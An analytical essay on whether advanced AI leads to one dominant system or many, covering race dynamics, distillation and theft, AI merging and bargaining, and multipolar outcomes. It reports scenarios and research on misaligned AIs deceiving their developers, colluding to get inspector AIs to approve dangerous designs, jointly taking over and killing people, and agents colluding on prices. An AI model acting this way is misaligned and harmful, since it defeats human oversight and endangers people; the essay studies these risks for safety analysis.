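Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop the leader after the income gap had reached fivefold. A medium-strength package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and learning prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI, but in only 6 percent of those with it.

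The model leaves out alliances against the leader, loss of control over AI, and any tendency for followers to try harder as they fall further behind. Including that tendency could make the gap very large but finite, rather than endlessly growing. The model also treats a country or group of countries as one actor, so even if the United States pulled away from China, several American companies might still be level with each other.

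### How followers catch up

The largest self-reinforcing effect in Sytsma's simulations depends on the assumption that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up from automated AI research after ideas have spread. Nobody has measured that share. If it is much smaller, the leader's rivals would speed up almost as much as the leader does.

The leader can help rivals catch up by selling access to its models. Suppose a company uses each model to help build the next, and spends $10 billion on research for each of three generations. If it then sells access to the third model, a rival can use that model to develop a fourth without spending most of the $30 billion. Recursive self-improvement would then help the rival as well as the leader.

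This argument better explains how a rival might stay close than how it might get ahead. The leader has the third model first and can start on the fourth before anyone else sees the third. The rival also needs enough chips to train a fourth model, and a model may be less useful for research to people who don't know which of the leader's experiments failed. Still, if the rival has the chips, the leader's selling access could keep the rival's lag down to about the time between the leader finishing a model and releasing it.

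The leader could try to forbid customers from using its model to build competing ones, but this would be hard to enforce because a request to fix a training program looks much the same whether it comes from a rival or a university. A more reliable method is to keep the best model for internal research and sell weaker or narrower ones. The leader would then give up some of the income that would pay for chips and some of the experience it would gain from wider use, which are the two economic loops in Sytsma's model. It could also lose customers to rivals.

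Distillation is a more direct way to use a competitor's model. A developer usually trains its own model on the stronger model's answers, though using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers can have a similar effect. Anthropic has said several times that it traced such attempts to Chinese developers. On Artificial Analysis' index, the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, despite having less compute. scaling01 thinks distillation explains some of this. Other possible reasons scaling01 gives include that catching up is easier than making an advance first, and that developers can train specifically for the abilities that well-known benchmarks measure.

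Distillation works only while the follower has access to a model better than its own. So it should shorten the lag behind released models more than the lag behind private ones, and it does little to help a follower take the lead.

Published research and staff who change employers spread methods as well as results. A researcher who knows that an approach worked can save a new employer months of failed experiments without taking any files. Staff could keep spreading knowledge this way even if the leader stopped publishing research and selling its best models. But this may happen less if AI does most of the research, because fewer people would understand how the newest models work and the AI systems making the discoveries couldn't move to another company.

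A rival could close the gap overnight by stealing the leader's model, because a model is a file that can be copied. The thief could use the stolen model to help develop the next one, but would not get the leader's future improvements or the chips to run as many copies. If progress is exponential, the leader would have to keep improving faster than the thief to regain its advantage. If progress is hyperbolic, a theft near the asymptote could matter much more, because it would erase the largest lead the leader had ever had. Security may therefore matter as much as research in determining whether a private lead lasts.

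### What keeps a leader ahead

Chips are much harder to copy than ideas. Stewart reports that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

A large advantage in chips can matter more than a few months' lead. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a four-month lead in algorithms lets a developer do 1.4 times as much with the same chips, while seven times as many chips let it do seven times as much. Two countries with equally good models could therefore run very different numbers of copies and experiments, a difference that the lag between their public models doesn't measure. scaling01 similarly argues that in a conflict, it would matter how many copies each side could run and how fast.

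But several companies hold the American share. If five companies split it equally, each would have about 14 percent of the world's total, not much more than all of China has. These figures also count chips by location, and people elsewhere can rent them. Compute is a strong reason to expect American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but a weaker reason to expect one American company to pull far ahead of the others.

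Private automation of research could do more to separate companies with similar numbers of chips. If a developer uses its newest model for research for four months before releasing it, rivals without an equally good model have to work with tools that are four months older. If the newer tools speed up research a lot, the delay also sets those rivals back in building the next generation of models. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong private models and both sped up in 2026, so neither has been alone in this position for long. A follower without a good model of its own is at a greater disadvantage, particularly if the leaders stop releasing their best models.

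A leader can also give up some of its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

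If the delay pushed back all of Anthropic's progress by six weeks, the company would lose about 1.6 points on the ECI at the average rate of progress, or a factor of 1.3 in effective compute if effective compute grows tenfold a year. The median model has stayed in first place for slightly more than six weeks. The actual loss is probably smaller, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

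The training delay seems to have an even smaller effect on the world. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause on releases may have a larger effect on developers' relative positions, because it will make Anthropic look further behind in public than it is and leave competitors with less to copy.

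## Whether many AIs would act as one

If no developer pulls far ahead, the world may have several superhuman AIs at once, each running as millions of copies. If these AIs could reliably act together, people would face something much like a single superintelligence. People who find the prospect of several AIs reassuring usually expect them to keep one another in check.

### When copies count as one AI

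There are at least five ways to test whether a million copies of one model are one AI or a million, and the results depend on who runs the copies.

| Test | One company runs all the copies | A thousand owners run them |
|---|---|---|
| Do they have the same parameters? | Yes | Yes, until owners retrain them |
| Do they share a memory? | Only if the company connects them | No |
| Do they share goals? | Same trained tendencies, different tasks | Same trained tendencies, sometimes opposed tasks |
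| Does one party control them? | Yes | No |
| Could they come into serious conflict? | Unlikely | Yes |

Copies of a model can work against each other even though their parameters are identical. If two law firms on opposite sides of a case use the same model, one copy may try to defeat the other. Evans and colleagues compare groups of agents to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge and attorney are well defined, whoever fills them.

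Sharing a memory brings copies of an AI closer to being one mind, because each can use what the others have learned. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes 400,000 copies of an AI called Agent-5 that share a memory bank and work as "a near-perfect hive mind". Even earlier in the scenario, the AI company's staff use the model's name for the whole collective and rarely for a particular copy.

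Goals are harder to judge, because copying an AI doesn't always produce a shared goal. A million copies that all want the same company to be profitable share a goal, but if each copy wants to keep itself running, their goals differ and they could end up fighting over chips. *AI 2027* assumes that individual copies don't care whether they are shut down, while the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, as human organisations do.

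Which test matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that AI exceeds humanity in total work, all the copies' output counts, even if they don't act together. If the claim is about power, the tests of control and conflict seem best. We treat a country as one actor, even though its citizens want different things, because they mostly settle their disputes under one government, and we stop doing so in a civil war. By that standard, a million copies in one company's data centres are one actor as long as the company controls them. If they have a thousand owners, they are many actors, unless the copies have goals of their own that override their owners' instructions.

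Copies might also coordinate without communicating. Suppose two copies must each decide whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does. But a copy might expect the other to reason just as it does. If *p* is the probability that they make the same choice, cooperating brings 3*p* points on average and defecting brings *p* + 5(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither copy's choice causes the other's.

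### Merging instead of trading

AIs with different parameters and different goals could still decide to become one. *Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and staff don't always do what the owners want.

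Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early design for digital money, argues that AIs could merge by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then giving it all their information and property. They would have to check its goals only once, while building it. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, because both sides could watch the construction. If so, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

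A weighted average doesn't always produce a compromise, though. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and a gram of steel makes one of either. If the merged AI gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staples 0.4, and every extra item is as valuable as the last, it will make only paperclips. The AI that wanted staples would have no reason to agree to this. If each AI's satisfaction instead grows with the logarithm of the number of items, the merged AI will use 60 percent of the steel for paperclips and 40 percent for staples. AIs that value every extra item equally would need another arrangement, such as a fixed division of resources or a lottery.

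Dai also considers minds that can't merge but can modify themselves. They could all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to check that each had done so. But this process might stop before producing a singleton, because once only two groups were left, there would be no third party.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai uses the idea to challenge a hope of Robin Hanson's. Hanson compared people in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. People wouldn't have useful skills to offer, but they could live well if the robots protected human property with the same laws they used among themselves. Dai replies that AIs that could merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people couldn't count on such laws to protect them.

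### Bargains that leave people out

Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't take part in the bargaining. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he imagines humanity alongside twenty superintelligences with different goals, and expects that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He expects this because he thinks a superintelligence could check another's promises by reasoning about its code, which people couldn't do.

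He applies this to the idea of using one AI to check another. Suppose one AI designs tiny machines and a second inspects the designs on behalf of people. Secretly, the designer wants staples and the inspector wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any inspector that approved a dangerous design. An inspector that could verify this commitment would have a reason to approve the design.

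In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that people can make such collusion difficult by using several different inspectors, giving each only the information it needs, and preventing them from remembering earlier jobs. A single inspector that reports the problem is then enough to expose it. If ten inspectors each have an 80 percent chance of accepting the designer's offer and decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is only 11 percent. If they are copies that always decide alike, it is still 80 percent.

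Yudkowsky's argument also holds only if people have too little to offer AIs or threaten them with. While people still run the power stations and chip factories, an AI may prefer an imperfect deal with them to no deal. If AIs can run these themselves, his argument becomes much stronger.

AIs could exclude people without merging. In the late nineteenth century, European powers acted together to divide most of Africa among themselves, largely by negotiation, but they remained rival states and later fought each other. Several AIs could similarly remain separate by the conflict test and still give people no useful way to play them off against each other.

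### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a bargain of this kind between an American and a Chinese AI in one of its two endings. By 2028 the American AI, Agent-5, is far beyond the best human experts in every field, while its Chinese rival is mildly superhuman. Both have goals that their developers didn't intend, and the goals differ. Each AI persuades its own country to build new weapons against the other.

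In 2029 the two AIs propose that America and China replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It inherits a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, though people believe its goal is for both countries to flourish. It waits until it controls a huge robot economy, then kills almost everyone in 2030.

The replacement happens gradually, which is supposed to discourage cheating. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing infrastructure and has converted 30 of them to Consensus-1. If one side breaks the deal, it has 70 units left against 130, made up of its own 30 converted units and the other side's 100. Cheating therefore gets less attractive as the replacement proceeds.

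This works less well between unequal sides. If the stronger side has 300 units and the weaker has 100, the stronger side still leads 210 to 190 after 30 percent of the replacement. It keeps its majority until a third of the replacement is done, so until then the weaker side needs another way to prevent cheating. In general, a stronger side with *S* units keeps its majority over a weaker side with *W* units until it has converted a fraction (*S* − *W*)/2*S* of its infrastructure.

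The deal depends on several other assumptions:

- People don't discover what either AI really wants, and they let the AIs design the successor.
- Both AIs can verify the successor's goals. *AI 2027* expects this to be easy once somebody has solved the problem of aligning superintelligences, but it acknowledges that it is impossible today.
- The weaker AI can do enough damage to be worth a share of the future.
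- No AI outside the deal is strong enough to upset it.
- The copies of each AI accept a bargain made on behalf of the whole collective.

### Why the AIs might not reach a deal

In *AI 2027 response*, Gatlen accepts that both AIs could gain from the agreement but doubts they could carry it out. The Chinese AI would have to check the work of a much more capable partner that might be deceiving it. The AIs would also need a way to extract their goals from their parameters and combine them in a new system. Gatlen gives a 90 percent chance that doing this with more than 99 percent accuracy would take Agent-5 over a year. In that time, people might become suspicious, or somebody might build a better AI.

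Gatlen suggests that a lottery might be simpler. Suppose that if the AIs fought, there would be a 40 percent chance that Agent-5 won, a 10 percent chance that the Chinese AI won, and a 50 percent chance that both were destroyed. If they instead agreed to delete one of them at random, with an 80 percent chance that Agent-5 survived and a 20 percent chance that the Chinese AI did, each would double its chance of survival. Any lottery that gave Agent-5 between a 40 and a 90 percent chance would be better for both than fighting. But the loser would still have to accept deletion, and nobody would be powerful enough to force it to.

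The wide range of acceptable deals is itself a problem, because each AI would want the end of the range that favoured it. An AI might also refuse a fair deal today if it expected to be much stronger in three months. In the scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, two misaligned AIs negotiate with a third, Elara-3, which is loyal to the United States and will soon overtake them. To stop the balance of power from shifting before Consensus-1 is ready, countries have to shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year.

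Humanity gets a share this time because Elara-3 obtains a quarter of space for the United States and its allies. The result depends on what the AIs want and how well they bargain. The scenario's author says the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds partly because that was easier to model. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1, and another in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that served the interests of many nations. Both endings had problems, but the author isn't sure whether that reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination.

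Human control could keep AIs from merging. Dai points out that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't, because the other AI couldn't be sure that people wouldn't rewrite the agreement later. Dai mainly worries that safe AIs might then lose to AIs that can cooperate more freely. But if different owners kept control of all the leading AIs, this obstacle would also be a reason to expect the AIs to stay separate.

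Training could make cooperation harder too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers train AI in settings that don't respond to it. Benchmarks and stored text stay the same however a model behaves, but people, institutions and other AIs adapt. In one of the paper's examples, every system does its own job correctly, yet hundreds of people can't get a restaurant table while tables stand empty. Three competing reservation systems make false bookings to secure tables for their users, restaurants respond by overbooking, and pricing programs count the false bookings as demand.

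Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a more intelligent AI would struggle to predict these reactions, because its arrival would create situations with no precedent in its data, and other agents would change their behaviour once they knew it was predicting them. The number of possible combinations also grows too fast to model. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs trained separately would cooperate smoothly when they first met. It is a weaker objection to Dai and Yudkowsky, who expect AIs to inspect one another or build a successor together, which would reduce the need to guess.

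Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society settles on good arrangements and avoids harmful ones. AIs that worked together perfectly at humanity's expense would not be cooperating in this sense, so the paper's title is compatible with the outcome Yudkowsky fears.

### How similar today's models are

AIs from different companies may already be more alike than their owners intend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong, using one set of test results from 349 models and another from 71. Models often agreed on wrong answers, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

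In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 percent of the questions in one set, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those. Neither company had announced any direct relationship between the models, but agreement that close suggests a common origin. Pairs of models with less evidence of a common origin also tend to give the same wrong answers.

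A smaller test found signs of the same thing in better-known models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three Claude models 46 questions from GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test. All four got the same six questions wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared. But one comparison between two models involved only the 12 questions both got wrong and wasn't statistically significant. Some of the test questions may also have been faulty.

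However, the models aren't interchangeable. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 calculation problems and compared their patterns of answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's pattern had a correlation of only about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the others.

Even correlations of this size would make it much less useful to have one AI check another. If two models each make mistakes on a fraction *e* of problems and their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong on a fraction

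*e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*)

If two models are each wrong on 10 percent of problems and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.38 to 0.54, both are wrong on 4.4 to 5.9 percent. Drexler's inspectors could therefore miss the same danger without any secret agreement, because they learned from similar data.

AIs that make the same mistakes don't necessarily share goals, just as two students who learned from the same bad textbook may still compete for the same job. The finding that more accurate models make more similar errors suggests that better AI won't automatically be more diverse. But those models were trained largely on human writing, and superintelligences that learned mostly from their own experiments might differ much more.

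### Experiments on cooperation

Language models can learn to cooperate in simple games, sometimes at other people's expense. Trivedi and colleagues cite a study by Fish and colleagues (2026) in which pricing agents based on language models acted as competing sellers in a market with few firms. The agents charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Trivedi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2025) in which agents that sold several goods divided the markets among themselves.

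These results resemble Yudkowsky's prediction on a very small scale, since the sellers gain and the customers are left out. They also show that agents don't need to merge or read one another's code to cooperate. But the agents faced the same competitors repeatedly, which makes cooperation much easier.

Tonini and Galke (2025) found that competition between groups can lead language-model agents to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues object that the game already had the conditions known to favour cooperation: repeated meetings, identifiable partners and fixed rules.

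In the earlier example, an agent that defects against a cooperative partner gains 2 extra points in that round. If the partner never cooperates again, the defector gets 2 fewer points in every later round. Cooperating therefore earns at least as many points on average as defecting, as long as the chance of another round is always at least 50 percent.

An AI that could seize permanent control of the world would have no later rounds to worry about. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that AIs could cooperate while none can win outright, but very little about what they would do once one can win. At that point they would need something like Consensus-1, and none of these games tests whether two AIs can build a successor that both have good reason to trust.

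## The outcomes if no single superintelligence emerges

If AIs don't merge into one system and none comes to dominate the others, very different outcomes are still possible. Rival companies or states might control a few superintelligences between them. A huge number of AI agents might form an economy that nobody leads. One group of people might control most AI, even though no single system is superintelligent. Or AI might stay limited and spread slowly. These outcomes can overlap, and one can turn into another.

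### A few rival superintelligences

In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each with a million copies of one to three of its smartest AIs. He counted these as about ten minds that would "get to decide almost everything".

Several such minds can last only if the leader doesn't disable the others while it is ahead. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They assume that the AIs seek power and that the first will attack any potential rival as soon as it can. Let *L* be how far the second AI lags behind the first, *A* the time the first needs to plan and carry out an attack, and *D* the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first AI ends up alone if

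*A* < *L* + *D*

Suppose the second AI is 50 days behind the first and needs 20 days to prepare its defence, so it is ready after 70 days. An attack that takes the first AI 60 days succeeds, even though the defence takes only a third as long, but one that takes 80 days comes too late.

The formula doesn't include the length of the takeoff because the model gives both AIs the same takeoff time. Bostrom's point that a given lead matters more in a fast takeoff can still hold, since an AI that improves faster would probably also need less time to attack.

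Attack may be easier than defence when neither side has invested much in security. If a program has 20 flaws and each side finds one at random, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding a flaw the defender hasn't fixed. If both sides find all 20, the attack fails. So several AIs are more likely to survive if they fix nearly all their weaknesses before anyone attacks.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate their model with examples. With an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and the same defence time, the chance falls to about 0.3 percent. Nobody knows which set of numbers is more realistic.

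If rival superintelligences emerged, most people would use whichever AI their country or employer had chosen. They might get excellent medicine and cheap goods from it. A few governments, company heads and AIs would make the important decisions, and everyone's safety would depend on the balance of power among them.

The main danger is war. Kokotajlo expects governments to see a rival's intelligence explosion as they would a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme, except that there is no strong norm against using superintelligence. He thinks rivals will want agreements but won't trust each other to keep them. To check compliance, each side would have to know where nearly all the other's chips were and what they were computing, and finding out what they were computing still needs a lot of research. According to *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, mutual deterrence might last for a while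 but would not hold off superintelligence for more than a few decades.

Evidence on how AI advisers behave in a crisis is limited. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated in some way, even when starting conditions were neutral and peaceful options were available. Those models are now old, and better ones might escalate less than human leaders would, because they can consider more possible outcomes and estimate their own uncertainty.

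### An economy of agents with no leader

An economy could remain without a leader only if capable AI were cheap enough for thousands of organisations to run and improve, and no owner could change or switch off most of it. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, in which 54 percent of respondents expected dozens of states and other actors to be able to develop frontier AI by 2035. Their *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* suggests that these respondents expect new algorithms or chips to make leading models smaller and cheaper.

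A person might have one AI agent that looks for cheaper insurance and another that negotiates the rent with the landlord's agent. Prices and contracts would change faster than people could follow. Nobody would be in charge, much like the world economy now. Governments would need their own AIs to see what they were regulating. This outcome is the closest to Naam's hope that billions of people with powerful AI would keep one another in check.

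A world with many AI agents could go badly even if every agent did what its owner wanted. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways a group of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that is worse for everyone than another they could have reached. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them to compete.

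In one demonstration of miscoordination, two language models made decisions for cars. One had learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and the other to the left, following Indian rules. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

If no single superintelligence emerges, multiple AI systems could come into conflict or collude. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested how well 15 language models shared fishing grounds, pastures and a limit on pollution. Even with the best models, the shared resource survived only 54 percent of the time. There is also evidence of collusion between algorithms in real markets. After German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two sellers.

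Better models will probably miscoordinate less often, because they can communicate better and predict one another more accurately. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as AI improves. For example, a pricing agent that is better at making money may also be better at colluding.

Large networks of agents can also turn small faults into big ones. In another test, one model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered factual questions about each version. Its accuracy fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The average loss of about 6 percent per rewrite might look acceptable to anyone who tested only a single step.

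Deliberate attacks can spread much faster. Gu and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents and found that one malicious image could compromise them all through ordinary exchanges. The number of steps this took grew with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of compromised agents doubles at each step, for example, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

### One group in control of many ordinary systems

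A group of people could also use AI to gain power that no one else could challenge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this "human takeover" and lists it separately from takeover by AI. The group might be a government, the leadership of a company, or a few officials who control both. It wouldn't need a superintelligence if it had enough competent systems to do the work of soldiers, police and clerks. The result would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though no single machine would be dominant.

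Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that these people can refuse orders. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 officers, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is about 0.004 percent. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

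AI could also free rulers from depending on taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and so tend to be less responsive to them. A government or company that collected most of the profits from AI would be in a similar position.

This outcome requires the group to control the leading models and the chips that run them, or at least the systems that matter for security. Nationalisation could bring that about. More than 60 percent of respondents in the CFR survey thought that nationalising a leading AI company, or a serious accident, would concentrate the ability to build frontier AI. Power could also shift towards companies, and 75 percent of respondents expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states.

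Daily life might be comfortable for many people. Crime could be low and public services fast, and elections might continue. But the state could predict and prevent protests, so people would keep their freedoms only as long as the group allowed it. The main danger is that the group's rule might never end. Earlier dictatorships could fall when the army changed sides, but an army of AIs that reliably obeyed the group would not do so.

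### Limited AI that spreads slowly

AI might become very useful without ever surpassing humanity as a whole. This could happen if some of the frictions listed by Genewein and colleagues persist, if companies take decades to reorganise around AI, or if governments hold it back. Work would change one job at a time. Hospitals, courts and schools would still look familiar, and most power would stay with the institutions that already have it.

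Many forecasters consider an outcome like this the most likely one for the next fifteen years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave, on average, a 35 percent chance that AI's impact in 2040 would be that of a "technology of the century", like electricity. They gave a 24 percent chance that it would be comparable to agriculture's and an 11 percent chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The remaining 30 percent was for effects smaller than any of these.

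The benefits could be spread very unevenly. In the CFR survey, 68 percent of respondents expected the productivity gains to go mainly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors.

A less obvious danger is that people prepare for a stronger AI than they get. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. If hospitals stopped training a type of specialist in 2028, and the AI still needed expert supervision in 2045, few specialists might be left to provide it.

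### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever tried to take it. They call this "gradual disempowerment", and it could follow from several of the outcomes above. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems can't work without human labour and thought.
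2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in nearly every role, and competition punishes organisations that don't use it.
3. The systems then have less reason to produce what people want.
4. Influence that people lose in one system makes it harder to keep influence in the others.
5. In the end people can't command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to secure what they need to live.

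Economic disempowerment can be relative, when people's share of the economy shrinks, or absolute, when they can buy less than before. Consumer spending is around 70 percent of the American economy. Suppose the economy becomes ten times as large while consumers' share falls to 7 percent. People can still buy as much as before, so their loss is relative, but 93 percent of the economy now serves other purposes. If the price of land rises in line with the whole economy, the same people can afford only a tenth as much land. Because food and housing require land, people begin to lose access to them in absolute terms.

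Something similar could happen to culture. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its believers usually died out with them. If AIs write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy human communities to carry it.

Aligning each AI with its owner isn't enough to prevent disempowerment, because the owners face the same pressures. A company's AI might faithfully advise it to replace its staff and lobby against a tax on AI, and a rival's AI might give the same advice. A government could respond by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent disempowerment.

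Workers would clearly lose bargaining power if nobody needed their work, but it is less clear that they would also lose the vote or that their votes would stop mattering. Norway has earned huge sums from oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. That suggests rules made while people still have leverage could last. People who own shares or land would also keep some economic power, at least for a while.

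The argument also depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while a fifth of all work still required people, those people could strike, and disempowerment might stop partway.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, because no single system or event causes it. It concludes that protection against this risk would depend more on how societies introduce AI and meet people's needs than on the AI's design.

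### Whether several AIs are safer than one

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several superintelligences would be safer than one. In their example, each new AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning its values fit humanity's. A single superintelligence would then have about a 10 percent chance of being safe. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be aligned, and humanity might survive with their help. Even if few AIs were aligned, people might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do.

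With ten AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

This is six and a half times the chance for a single AI, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power most agents, because few companies can afford to train leading models, and these models also share much of their training data. If the ten AIs came from three independent training efforts, and the AIs from each effort were either all aligned or all misaligned, the chance would be 27 percent. If all ten were either aligned or misaligned together, it would be 10 percent, the same as for one AI.

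The answer also depends on what the 10 percent means. It could mean that present training methods produce an aligned AI one time in ten, or that people are 90 percent sure the methods don't work at all. In the second case, training more AIs the same way would hardly help.

One aligned AI out of ten might not be enough to protect anyone, particularly if the other nine worked together. The table shows how the odds change with the number of aligned AIs that humanity needs.

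| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | If their alignment is independent | If all ten turn out alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 10% |

If humanity needs three or more aligned AIs to be safe, ten independently trained AIs are more dangerous than one. Similar training then helps, because it is the only realistic way to get many aligned AIs at once. The case for having many AIs therefore depends heavily on whether a few aligned ones can protect people from many others, which they might if defence is much easier than attack.

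Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that people could die as bystanders in a long conflict between AIs. If one aligned AI is enough for humanity to survive, but each year carries a 2 percent chance of a war that kills everyone, the 65 percent chance of survival would fall below 10 percent after 93 years. A single aligned superintelligence could presumably prevent such wars, so the one-time risk of building a single superintelligence might be safer in the long run. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recognise this possibility but still think humanity should prefer several AIs.

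In their example, alignment means agreement with humanity's values, but companies and governments will want AIs that serve them. Hammond and colleagues point out that ten AIs perfectly loyal to ten mutually hostile governments could still fight. Having multiple AIs protects people best when the AIs serve many different owners who have a way to settle their disputes.

### What forecasters expect

Most forecasts about advanced AI predict when it will surpass people. The few that predict how many such AIs there will be disagree, partly because they use different definitions.

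Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period* is a play-money prediction market on whether a lone superintelligence will become more powerful than any single government before a second superintelligence exists. The probability once stood at 64 percent, with only 18 traders. The market's condition is also much easier to meet than exceeding all of humanity combined, since a system could be stronger than any one government and still lose to several together.

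On the forecasting site Metaculus, people answering *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) choose between a singleton and a multipolar world. The forecast for a singleton was 50 percent when 54 people had answered and 33 percent when 59 had. Jacob Pfau quotes a much more precise Metaculus question, then at 45 percent, about whether the most powerful AI system will account for over half of world economic output within five years of the first transformative AI. But 58 Metaculus forecasters gave only a 3 percent chance in *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024).

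These forecasts are hard to reconcile. An AI that produced half the world's output would probably make its owner dominant, unless the owner was a government or the AI had escaped human control. The forecasts were also made at different times, and small groups of forecasters can produce erratic numbers.

Emerj's older survey, *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton*, asked 32 AI researchers with doctorates whether AI would unite or fragment as it developed. About 58 percent expected it to stay fragmented into many AIs, 21 percent expected it to unite, and 21 percent said neither or both. Those percentages match 14, 5 and 5 people, so perhaps only 24 of the 32 gave a usable answer. Those who expected fragmentation most often cited competition between companies and countries. Roman Yampolskiy, who expected unity, thought AIs would converge on the best algorithms and shared data.

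The CFR survey is larger and more recent, with 362 responses between April and June 2026. The respondents were mostly foreign policy experts in North America. Of these respondents, 54 percent expected frontier AI to spread widely and 46 percent expected concentration. The most concentrated answer available was "two to three actors", so respondents could not predict a single one. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61 percent expected concentration, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 or over.

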